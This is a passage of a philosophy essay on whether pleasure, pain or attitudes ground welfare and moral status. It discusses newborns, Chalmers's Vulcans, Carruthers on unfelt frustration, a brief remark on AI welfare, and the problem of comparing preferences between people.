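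These mistakes do not refute the phenomenal view. The pleasant taste of antifreeze misrepresents only the drink, and a defender can say that the pleasure of tasting it was good in itself. Evaluativism is a greater threat to the claim that people who feel pleasure are directly aware of its goodness. A feeling could represent something as good without being good itself, just as a picture can represent a fire without being hot. Rawlette's scientist might therefore have mistaken what the feeling represents for a quality of the feeling.

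Rawlette agrees that feelings represent value. Seeing a lion ahead is useless to someone, she says, unless he also has access to his brain's assessment that the lion's presence is bad. But she thinks the mind represents this danger through something that is itself bad, an unpleasant experience. She doubts that a neutral marker could work as well, because Brand's leprosy patients ignored signals that did not hurt. Carruthers can explain why an unpleasant signal motivates people without saying that it is bad in itself, because in his theory valence affects behaviour by influencing decisions and attention.

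Even so, a feeling can be inaccurate and still matter. Suppose Parfit's man needs an operation to save his life. While the surgeon is cutting, the pain represents what is happening to his body as bad, and on the whole it is wrong, because the cutting will save him. He could know this and still be in agony. The pain's inaccuracy gives him a reason not to run from the surgeon, but no reason to choose the Tuesday appointment, when the same operation will hurt much more.

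## Minds with feelings but no opinions, and minds with opinions but no good or bad feelings

Parfit's man can form a view of his operation, however odd, but a newborn baby does not yet have the idea of something being bad. When a nurse pricks her heel to take blood, the baby screams and pulls her foot away, but she lacks that idea, so she does not judge that anything bad has happened. Almost everyone still thinks the prick was bad for her.

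The philosopher Eden Lin uses newborns to test *welfare subjectivism*, the theory that something is good or bad for a person in itself only if she has the right kind of attitude to it. This is the attitude view extended from experiences to everything else. In condensed form, the argument runs:

1. Some things, such as pain, are bad for newborns.
2. According to a subjectivist theory, something is bad for someone only if she has a certain attitude to it.
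3. Newborns do not have attitudes of that kind.
4. So the theory is false of newborns.

The third premise is easy to defend against the theories that give opinion the most authority. Sumner's theory requires a newborn to be satisfied or dissatisfied with her life as a whole, and she is neither. She also has no values in Raibley's demanding sense. Appealing to idealised attitudes does not help these theories much either. A newborn who knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about them would be so unlike a real newborn that it is unclear why her preferences should settle what is good for the baby.

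A subjectivist may answer that the theory is only about adults. Sumner remarks in passing that infants, small children and adults fare well in different ways. Lin thinks that if a theory is false of newborns, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if nobody meant it to cover them. This seems right for pain. A pinprick is presumably bad for a baby and her mother for the same reason, and that reason can't be an opinion about the pain, since the baby has none.

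Bradford uses the examples of toads and shrimps to argue against conditionalism, the view that pain is bad only for those who dislike it. These animals may feel pain without being able to take any attitude toward it. If so, conditionalists have to say that the animals' pain is not bad. Nobody knows whether shrimps feel anything, but Bradford's argument relies only on the claim that if a shrimp did feel pain, the pain would be bad for it.

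### Whether a simple aversion is enough

Attitude theorists can reply that neither Heathwood's mental "thumbs up" nor the opposite reaction requires a judgement. A baby who cannot think "this is bad" can still be averse to what she is feeling, and perhaps a toad can too. Pallies's theory requires only pleasure and displeasure, so it covers any baby who can take displeasure in a pinprick.

However, the aversion has to be more than a tendency to pull away. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies mentions two imaginary cases in which a being has something at stake but no urge to act. Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers" care a great deal about the weather but are not disposed to do anything about it. David Lewis describes a madman whose pain does not move him to relieve it, though it is surely still bad for him. If an attitude makes pain bad in cases like these, the sufferer must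 feel that attitude.

This reply probably lets the attitude view explain why the newborn's pain is bad, but it brings that view very close to the phenomenal view. Attitude theorists who give it accept that a felt aversion, which is not an opinion, is enough to make her pain bad. They then disagree with the phenomenal view only about whether the pain is bad because it is unpleasant or because she is averse to it. Nothing in the newborn's case supports letting her later judgement, or anyone else's, override what she felt.

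A subjectivist who wants to keep the authority of opinion can let different attitudes determine welfare for different people. *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, a draft paper, proposes *disjunctive subjectivism*, the view that a person's welfare depends on her judgements about what is intrinsically good or bad for her, or on her desires if she is incapable of such judgements.

The draft brings in judgements because of a paradox that the philosopher Ben Bradley found in simpler theories based on desire. Suppose a woman wants her life to go badly. This desire adds 5 if satisfied and subtracts 5 if not, and her other desires, satisfied and unsatisfied, come to +3. If her life is going well, the desire is unsatisfied, so her total is −2 and her life is going badly. But if her life is going badly, the desire is satisfied, so her total is +8 and her life is going well. Such a theory therefore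 gives no stable answer. The draft concludes that subjectivists need to appeal to a more complex attitude than desire for people who are capable of one.

Disjunctive subjectivism runs into trouble when someone gains the ability to judge what is good for him. Suppose a boy has the same kind of headache at three and at six, and hates it just as much both times. By six, he has learned to make such judgments, and his older brother has persuaded him that headaches are neither good nor bad. Disjunctive subjectivism implies that the headache was bad for him at three but not at six. It is hard to believe that gaining a new ability, and then making a mistake with it, could stop a pain he still hates from being bad for him.

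### Chalmers's Vulcans

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines the opposite kind of mind. His *Vulcans* are conscious beings who perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He takes the name from *Star Trek*, though its Vulcans have feelings and have learned to control them.

A Vulcan in Chalmers's sense would not eat good food for enjoyment, and would show no anger or joy. But she might devote her life to science or to helping the people around her, because she judges these to be important. As far as Chalmers knows, no human being is like this. The closest case he gives is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but who has plenty of positive feelings.

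Chalmers asks whether Vulcans have *moral status*, meaning they matter in moral decisions for their own sake. He describes a runaway trolley that will kill either one ordinary human or five Vulcans, and thinks it would be wrong to kill the five to save the one. He also says it would be "monstrous" to kill a Vulcan to save yourself an hour's drive. In his view, a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. He would not choose to become a Vulcan, because their experience is so much poorer, but he thinks that is a separate question.

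If he is right, a being can have full moral status without being able to feel good or bad. This contradicts *affective sentientism*, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer that only beings with such feelings have moral status. It also contradicts hedonism if the reason not to kill a Vulcan is that death would be bad for her, since hedonism implies that nothing can be bad for her. The phenomenal view is unaffected because it is about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and a Vulcan has none.

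Chalmers supports his intuition by imagining humans whose feelings are extremely faint. Suppose most people's feelings range from −10 to +10 and theirs range from −0.1 to +0.1. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is strange that reducing that small range to zero should make them not matter at all. If they matter only a hundredth as much, then real people with muted emotions presumably matter less than excitable people, a conclusion he also calls monstrous.

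Someone who accepts affective sentientism could say that the small step takes a mind from having something at stake to having nothing at stake. That difference is real, but this defense depends heavily on it. A scientist with faint feelings and a Vulcan scientist might have the same thoughts and make the same discoveries, and differ only in a brief satisfaction that the first barely notices.

### What Smithies says is missing

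Smithies, who defends a version of affective sentientism, suspects that people who sympathise with Vulcans have not imagined them properly. He adapts Feldman's case of an injured motorcyclist who is so heavily anaesthetised that he feels no sensations, yet is pleased to have survived. A Vulcan could not be pleased even in this way, so she is not pleased when she finishes a proof or sorry when her friend dies.

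Smithies also thinks the trolley cases confuse mattering for one's own sake with mattering because others care. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a commute, but rainforests matter only because conscious beings care about them, and he says the same could be true of Vulcans. Chalmers answers that even if we stipulate that a Vulcan's death will never affect anyone else, killing her would still be about as bad as killing a human. This reply seems fair, though the two still have opposite intuitions.

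Smithies also argues from Railton's idea that nothing can be good for a person if it could never engage her, an argument that does not rely on intuitions about killing. He interprets Railton's idea to mean that things can be good or bad for a being only if it has attitudes that give it reasons to act. He then argues that only attitudes that dispose the being to feel pleasure or displeasure can give it such reasons.

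Smithies's main example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman has an urge to turn on any radio he sees. He does not want to hear music or news, gets no pleasure from turning radios on, and does not mind when they are off. Smithies thinks Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, and that it does him no good, because he has no disposition to feel pleased at the thought of a radio being on. Vulcans lack such dispositions too, so on his view advancing science does a Vulcan no good either.

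Chalmers replies that Vulcans are not much like Radioman, because they believe their goals are worth achieving. Heathwood imagines a being closer to Radioman that plays chess to win but has no enthusiasm for winning and doesn't mind losing. He says it gets nothing out of a victory. That seems right, but the chess player doesn't think winning matters in the way the Vulcan scientist thinks science matters.

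The dispute then depends on whether an opinion can supply a reason without any feeling behind it. Smithies says it cannot. If a Vulcan believes for no good reason that science is important, her belief justifies nothing. If she has a good reason, that reason does the justifying, and her belief only passes the justification on. Feeling pleased about something, by contrast, needs no further reason, so the chain of reasons can stop there. If he is right, the woman's verdict on her evening of television also had no authority beyond that of whatever it was based on.

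Chalmers points out that the same argument would work against mathematics. Beliefs about numbers also need support, and philosophers have several accounts of what ultimately provides it, such as intuition or the way beliefs fit together. He sees no reason why beliefs about value should be harder to support. Korsgaard's depressed woman, who believes she has a reason to act but feels nothing about it, is some evidence for his view. But her reason is that she would later regret not acting, and a Vulcan will never regret anything. Smithies warns against relying on depressed people as evidence, because they still have some capacity for feeling.

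He thinks a being must have feelings to have any welfare, but unlike hedonists, he does not think welfare consists only of feelings. He takes the experience machine to show that a person's welfare depends on more than her experiences, so friendship and achievement may be good in themselves for someone who can take pleasure in them.

### Between Vulcans and blobs

Smithies also challenges Chalmers to say where moral status stops. He describes the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor, sees red things, and thinks "That is red." It doesn't care whether red things are present or whether it goes on existing. Smithies finds it very hard to believe that anything could be good or bad for the Blob.

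Chalmers is unsure whether a blob that only has sensations matters morally, but he is inclined to think that any creature capable of conscious thought does. He includes even "pure thinkers", who think about mathematics and philosophy but have no senses, no feelings and no wish to do anything, and says that killing one would be a very serious wrong. Many readers who want to protect Vulcans will hesitate to agree, because a pure thinker wouldn't object to being killed.

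Luke Roelofs's *motivational sentientism* would grant moral status to Vulcans but not to the Blob. On this view, a being has moral status if it has conscious states that present it with reasons to act. Pain does this, and a conscious judgement that something is important may do it too. If a Vulcan asked us to help with her research, we could see from her perspective why she wanted help. The Blob has no projects we could help with. Chalmers considers this view much better than affective sentientism, but rejects it because it would exclude pure thinkers. That exclusion counts in the view's favour for anyone who doubts that pure thinkers matter.

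Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, thinks all these theories focus on the wrong thing. In one example, Constanze has a medical condition that leaves her conscious but makes her experience exactly neutral, with no value for her on balance. If a treatment could give her good experiences, we would plainly have a reason to provide it for her sake, even if she had been born with the condition. So a person can matter even if her experience has never had any value for her.

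Van der Deijl objects to the view that Constanze matters because she has the capacity for a better life, since capacities come in degrees. A theory that requires an immediate capacity leaves her out, because she cannot enjoy anything now. A looser theory, on which it is enough that she could enjoy things after treatment, also includes a frozen embryo, which is not conscious. Van der Deijl proposes instead that every conscious being has a level of welfare, even if that level is zero, and that having one gives it moral status. A stone has no level of welfare, which is different from having a level of zero.

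On this theory, a Vulcan matters even if hedonism is true and her welfare is zero all her life. Killing her may still be less bad than killing an ordinary human, because under hedonism she would lose nothing by dying. We have reason to help Constanze because she could have a better life, but that reason does not apply to a Vulcan who could never acquire feelings.

Killing the Vulcan may be wrong for a reason unrelated to welfare, though. Chalmers and Smithies both link moral status to welfare, so both look for something that is bad for her. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, argues that a being's autonomy, its capacity to govern itself, can deserve respect even if nothing is good or bad for it. Phoebe's case makes this plausible, because Allan wronged her by overriding her decision, whether or not she was better off in the tank. Killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would likewise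 override her decision to spend her life on science. On this account, her opinions limit what other people may do to her, but they do not make anything good or bad for her.

### Frustrated desire that feels like nothing

Vulcans are at least conscious. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) notes that few philosophers think a being could matter without *phenomenal consciousness*, that is, if there were nothing it is like to be that being. Peter Carruthers, who explained valence as a representation of value, is one of the few who do.

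*Suffering without Subjectivity* (Carruthers, 2004) summarises Carruthers's 1999 argument that the most basic harm to any subject is a frustrated desire, and that the frustration need not feel like anything. The frustration consists of a desire for something and a belief that it isn't happening, both active together in the creature's decision-making. His example is an animal that wants to drink and believes that it isn't drinking.

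He reached this conclusion in two steps. First, he argued that an unpleasant sensation harms someone only because it frustrates her desire to be rid of it. Second, he argued that a creature who felt no disappointment when its desires were frustrated would still deserve sympathy. Together, these claims seem to imply that harm does not depend on feeling at all. By 2004 he acknowledged that many people would resist both steps, and that frustration without feeling was a very minimal kind of harm.

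In the 2004 paper, Carruthers therefore argues from pain itself instead, comparing it with colour. A monkey picks a piece of fruit because she sees that it is red, believes that red fruit is ripe and wants ripe fruit. He says her perception of red can do all this without being phenomenally conscious. Some animals even react to a colour directly, as male sticklebacks do when red enrages them in the breeding season. Similarly, a state could register damage to part of the body, drive the animal to protect that part, and be aversive in itself, without there being anything it is like to have that state. Carruthers thinks this would still be suffering.

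Carruthers had a practical reason to care whether suffering requires phenomenal consciousness. On his theory at the time, a perception or sensation is phenomenally conscious only if the creature can form thoughts about it. Scientists disagreed about whether even chimpanzees could do that, so most animals might have no phenomenal consciousness. If suffering required it, nobody would need to feel sorry for an injured dog. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd can either accept Carruthers's account of suffering or reject his theory of consciousness, and rejecting the theory seems to involve giving up less.

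The main objection is that nothing seems to matter to a creature if there is nothing it is like to be that creature. Lee argues in *Speciesism and Sentientism* that some non-human animals clearly have interests but that no non-conscious thing clearly does. Chalmers's cases also support the objection. Given a choice between one conscious human and five *zombies*, beings that function like humans but have no experience, he would save the human. Yet by Carruthers's definition the zombies have desires, and death would frustrate those desires. The definition also covers situations as ordinary as waiting for a kettle to boil. A man who is waiting wants tea and believes that he isn't drinking any, so he is already undergoing the basic kind of harm.

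Carruthers could say that the kettle is a very small harm and that people's intuitions about zombies come from picturing empty shells. Chalmers is not certain whether zombies matter. He would kill a conscious chicken to save a planet of zombies, partly because even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would justify saving a thousand zombies over one chicken. This is a reason for caution about beings that may not be conscious, but it is not evidence that unfelt frustration harms them.

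The question also arises for artificial minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* points out that if a desire without consciousness is enough for moral standing, some existing AI systems may already have it. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, finds this kind of view more counterintuitive than the consciousness requirement it would replace. Chalmers expects a different difficulty, because the first conscious AI systems may be unable to feel pleasure or pain, which would make them much like Vulcans.

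### Comparing one mind with another

Suppose that babies, toads and Vulcans all matter. Anyone who has to choose between them needs to compare what is at stake for each, and feelings seem better suited to that comparison than opinions.

On the phenomenal view, if two people have exactly the same kind of pain, it is equally bad for both. We can't compare different people's pains directly, but there is still a fact about whether one is worse than another. MichaelStJules suggests looking for that fact in a feeling's immediate effects on the mind. For felt desires, the measure might be how strongly the desire holds attention and how hard it is to think about anything else. He warns that this could fail between very different animals, since a pain that takes up all of a toad's attention may not be as intense as one that takes up all of a person's.

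Belief-like preferences are harder to compare, and MichaelStJules doubts that it can be done in general. A person's judgements about which things are better than others rank those things, and sometimes also give the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but they provide no unit shared with anyone else's judgements.

Suppose Ana and Ben must decide what to do with a legacy. Each judges how good three outcomes would be, and we add up their scores:

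| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Total | Ben's scores doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a hospice | 10 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Build a concert hall | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original scores, the hospice wins by 12 to 10. If we double Ben's scores, the concert hall wins by 16 to 14. Yet both sets of scores describe the same preferences. In each, Ben ranks the concert hall first and building nothing last, and he is equally willing to take risks. With the original scores, he is indifferent between the hospice for certain and a one-in-three chance of the concert hall with nothing otherwise, because a third of 6 is 2. With the doubled scores he is still indifferent, because a third of 12 is 4. We therefore can't find out which set to use by asking about Ben's own preferences.

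We could give everyone the same range, so that each person's best outcome scores 10 and the worst scores 0. Ben's scores would then be 3.3 for the hospice and 10 for the concert hall, and the concert hall would win by 14 to 13.3 in total. But this assumes that Ana and Ben have the same amount at stake, which is what we wanted to find out. MichaelStJules notes that people probably don't value even a year of healthy life equally, since parents of young children tend to be less willing than others to risk years of life for better health.

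Real preferences differ far more than Ana's and Ben's. He cites a survey in Ghana and Kenya that asked people to choose between saving a child's life and giving cash to the community. Even when the cash reached $10 million, the highest amount offered, 38% still chose to save the child. Among the rest, 54% already preferred the cash at amounts below $30,000. Moral convictions can widen these differences further. A strict believer in duty may judge a life that breaks even one duty far worse than her own, while a utilitarian may think her life is far worse than his because she has done so little good. Each could reasonably reject any scale that made the other's judgement count for more.

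Jacob Barrett argues that subjectivists can avoid the problem by basing well-being on desires instead of preferences. A preference only ranks one thing against another, but a desire may have its own strength, which we could compare with the strength of another person's desire. Critics object that no such theory deals plausibly with people who gain or lose desires, such as Parfit's addict, who gains a strong new desire every morning. Barrett still defends adding up satisfied and frustrated desires. But if a desire's strength is something felt, such as its pull on attention, then the Vulcan scientist has no desires that can be compared in this way, and her judgement that science matters cannot be weighed against a baby's pain.
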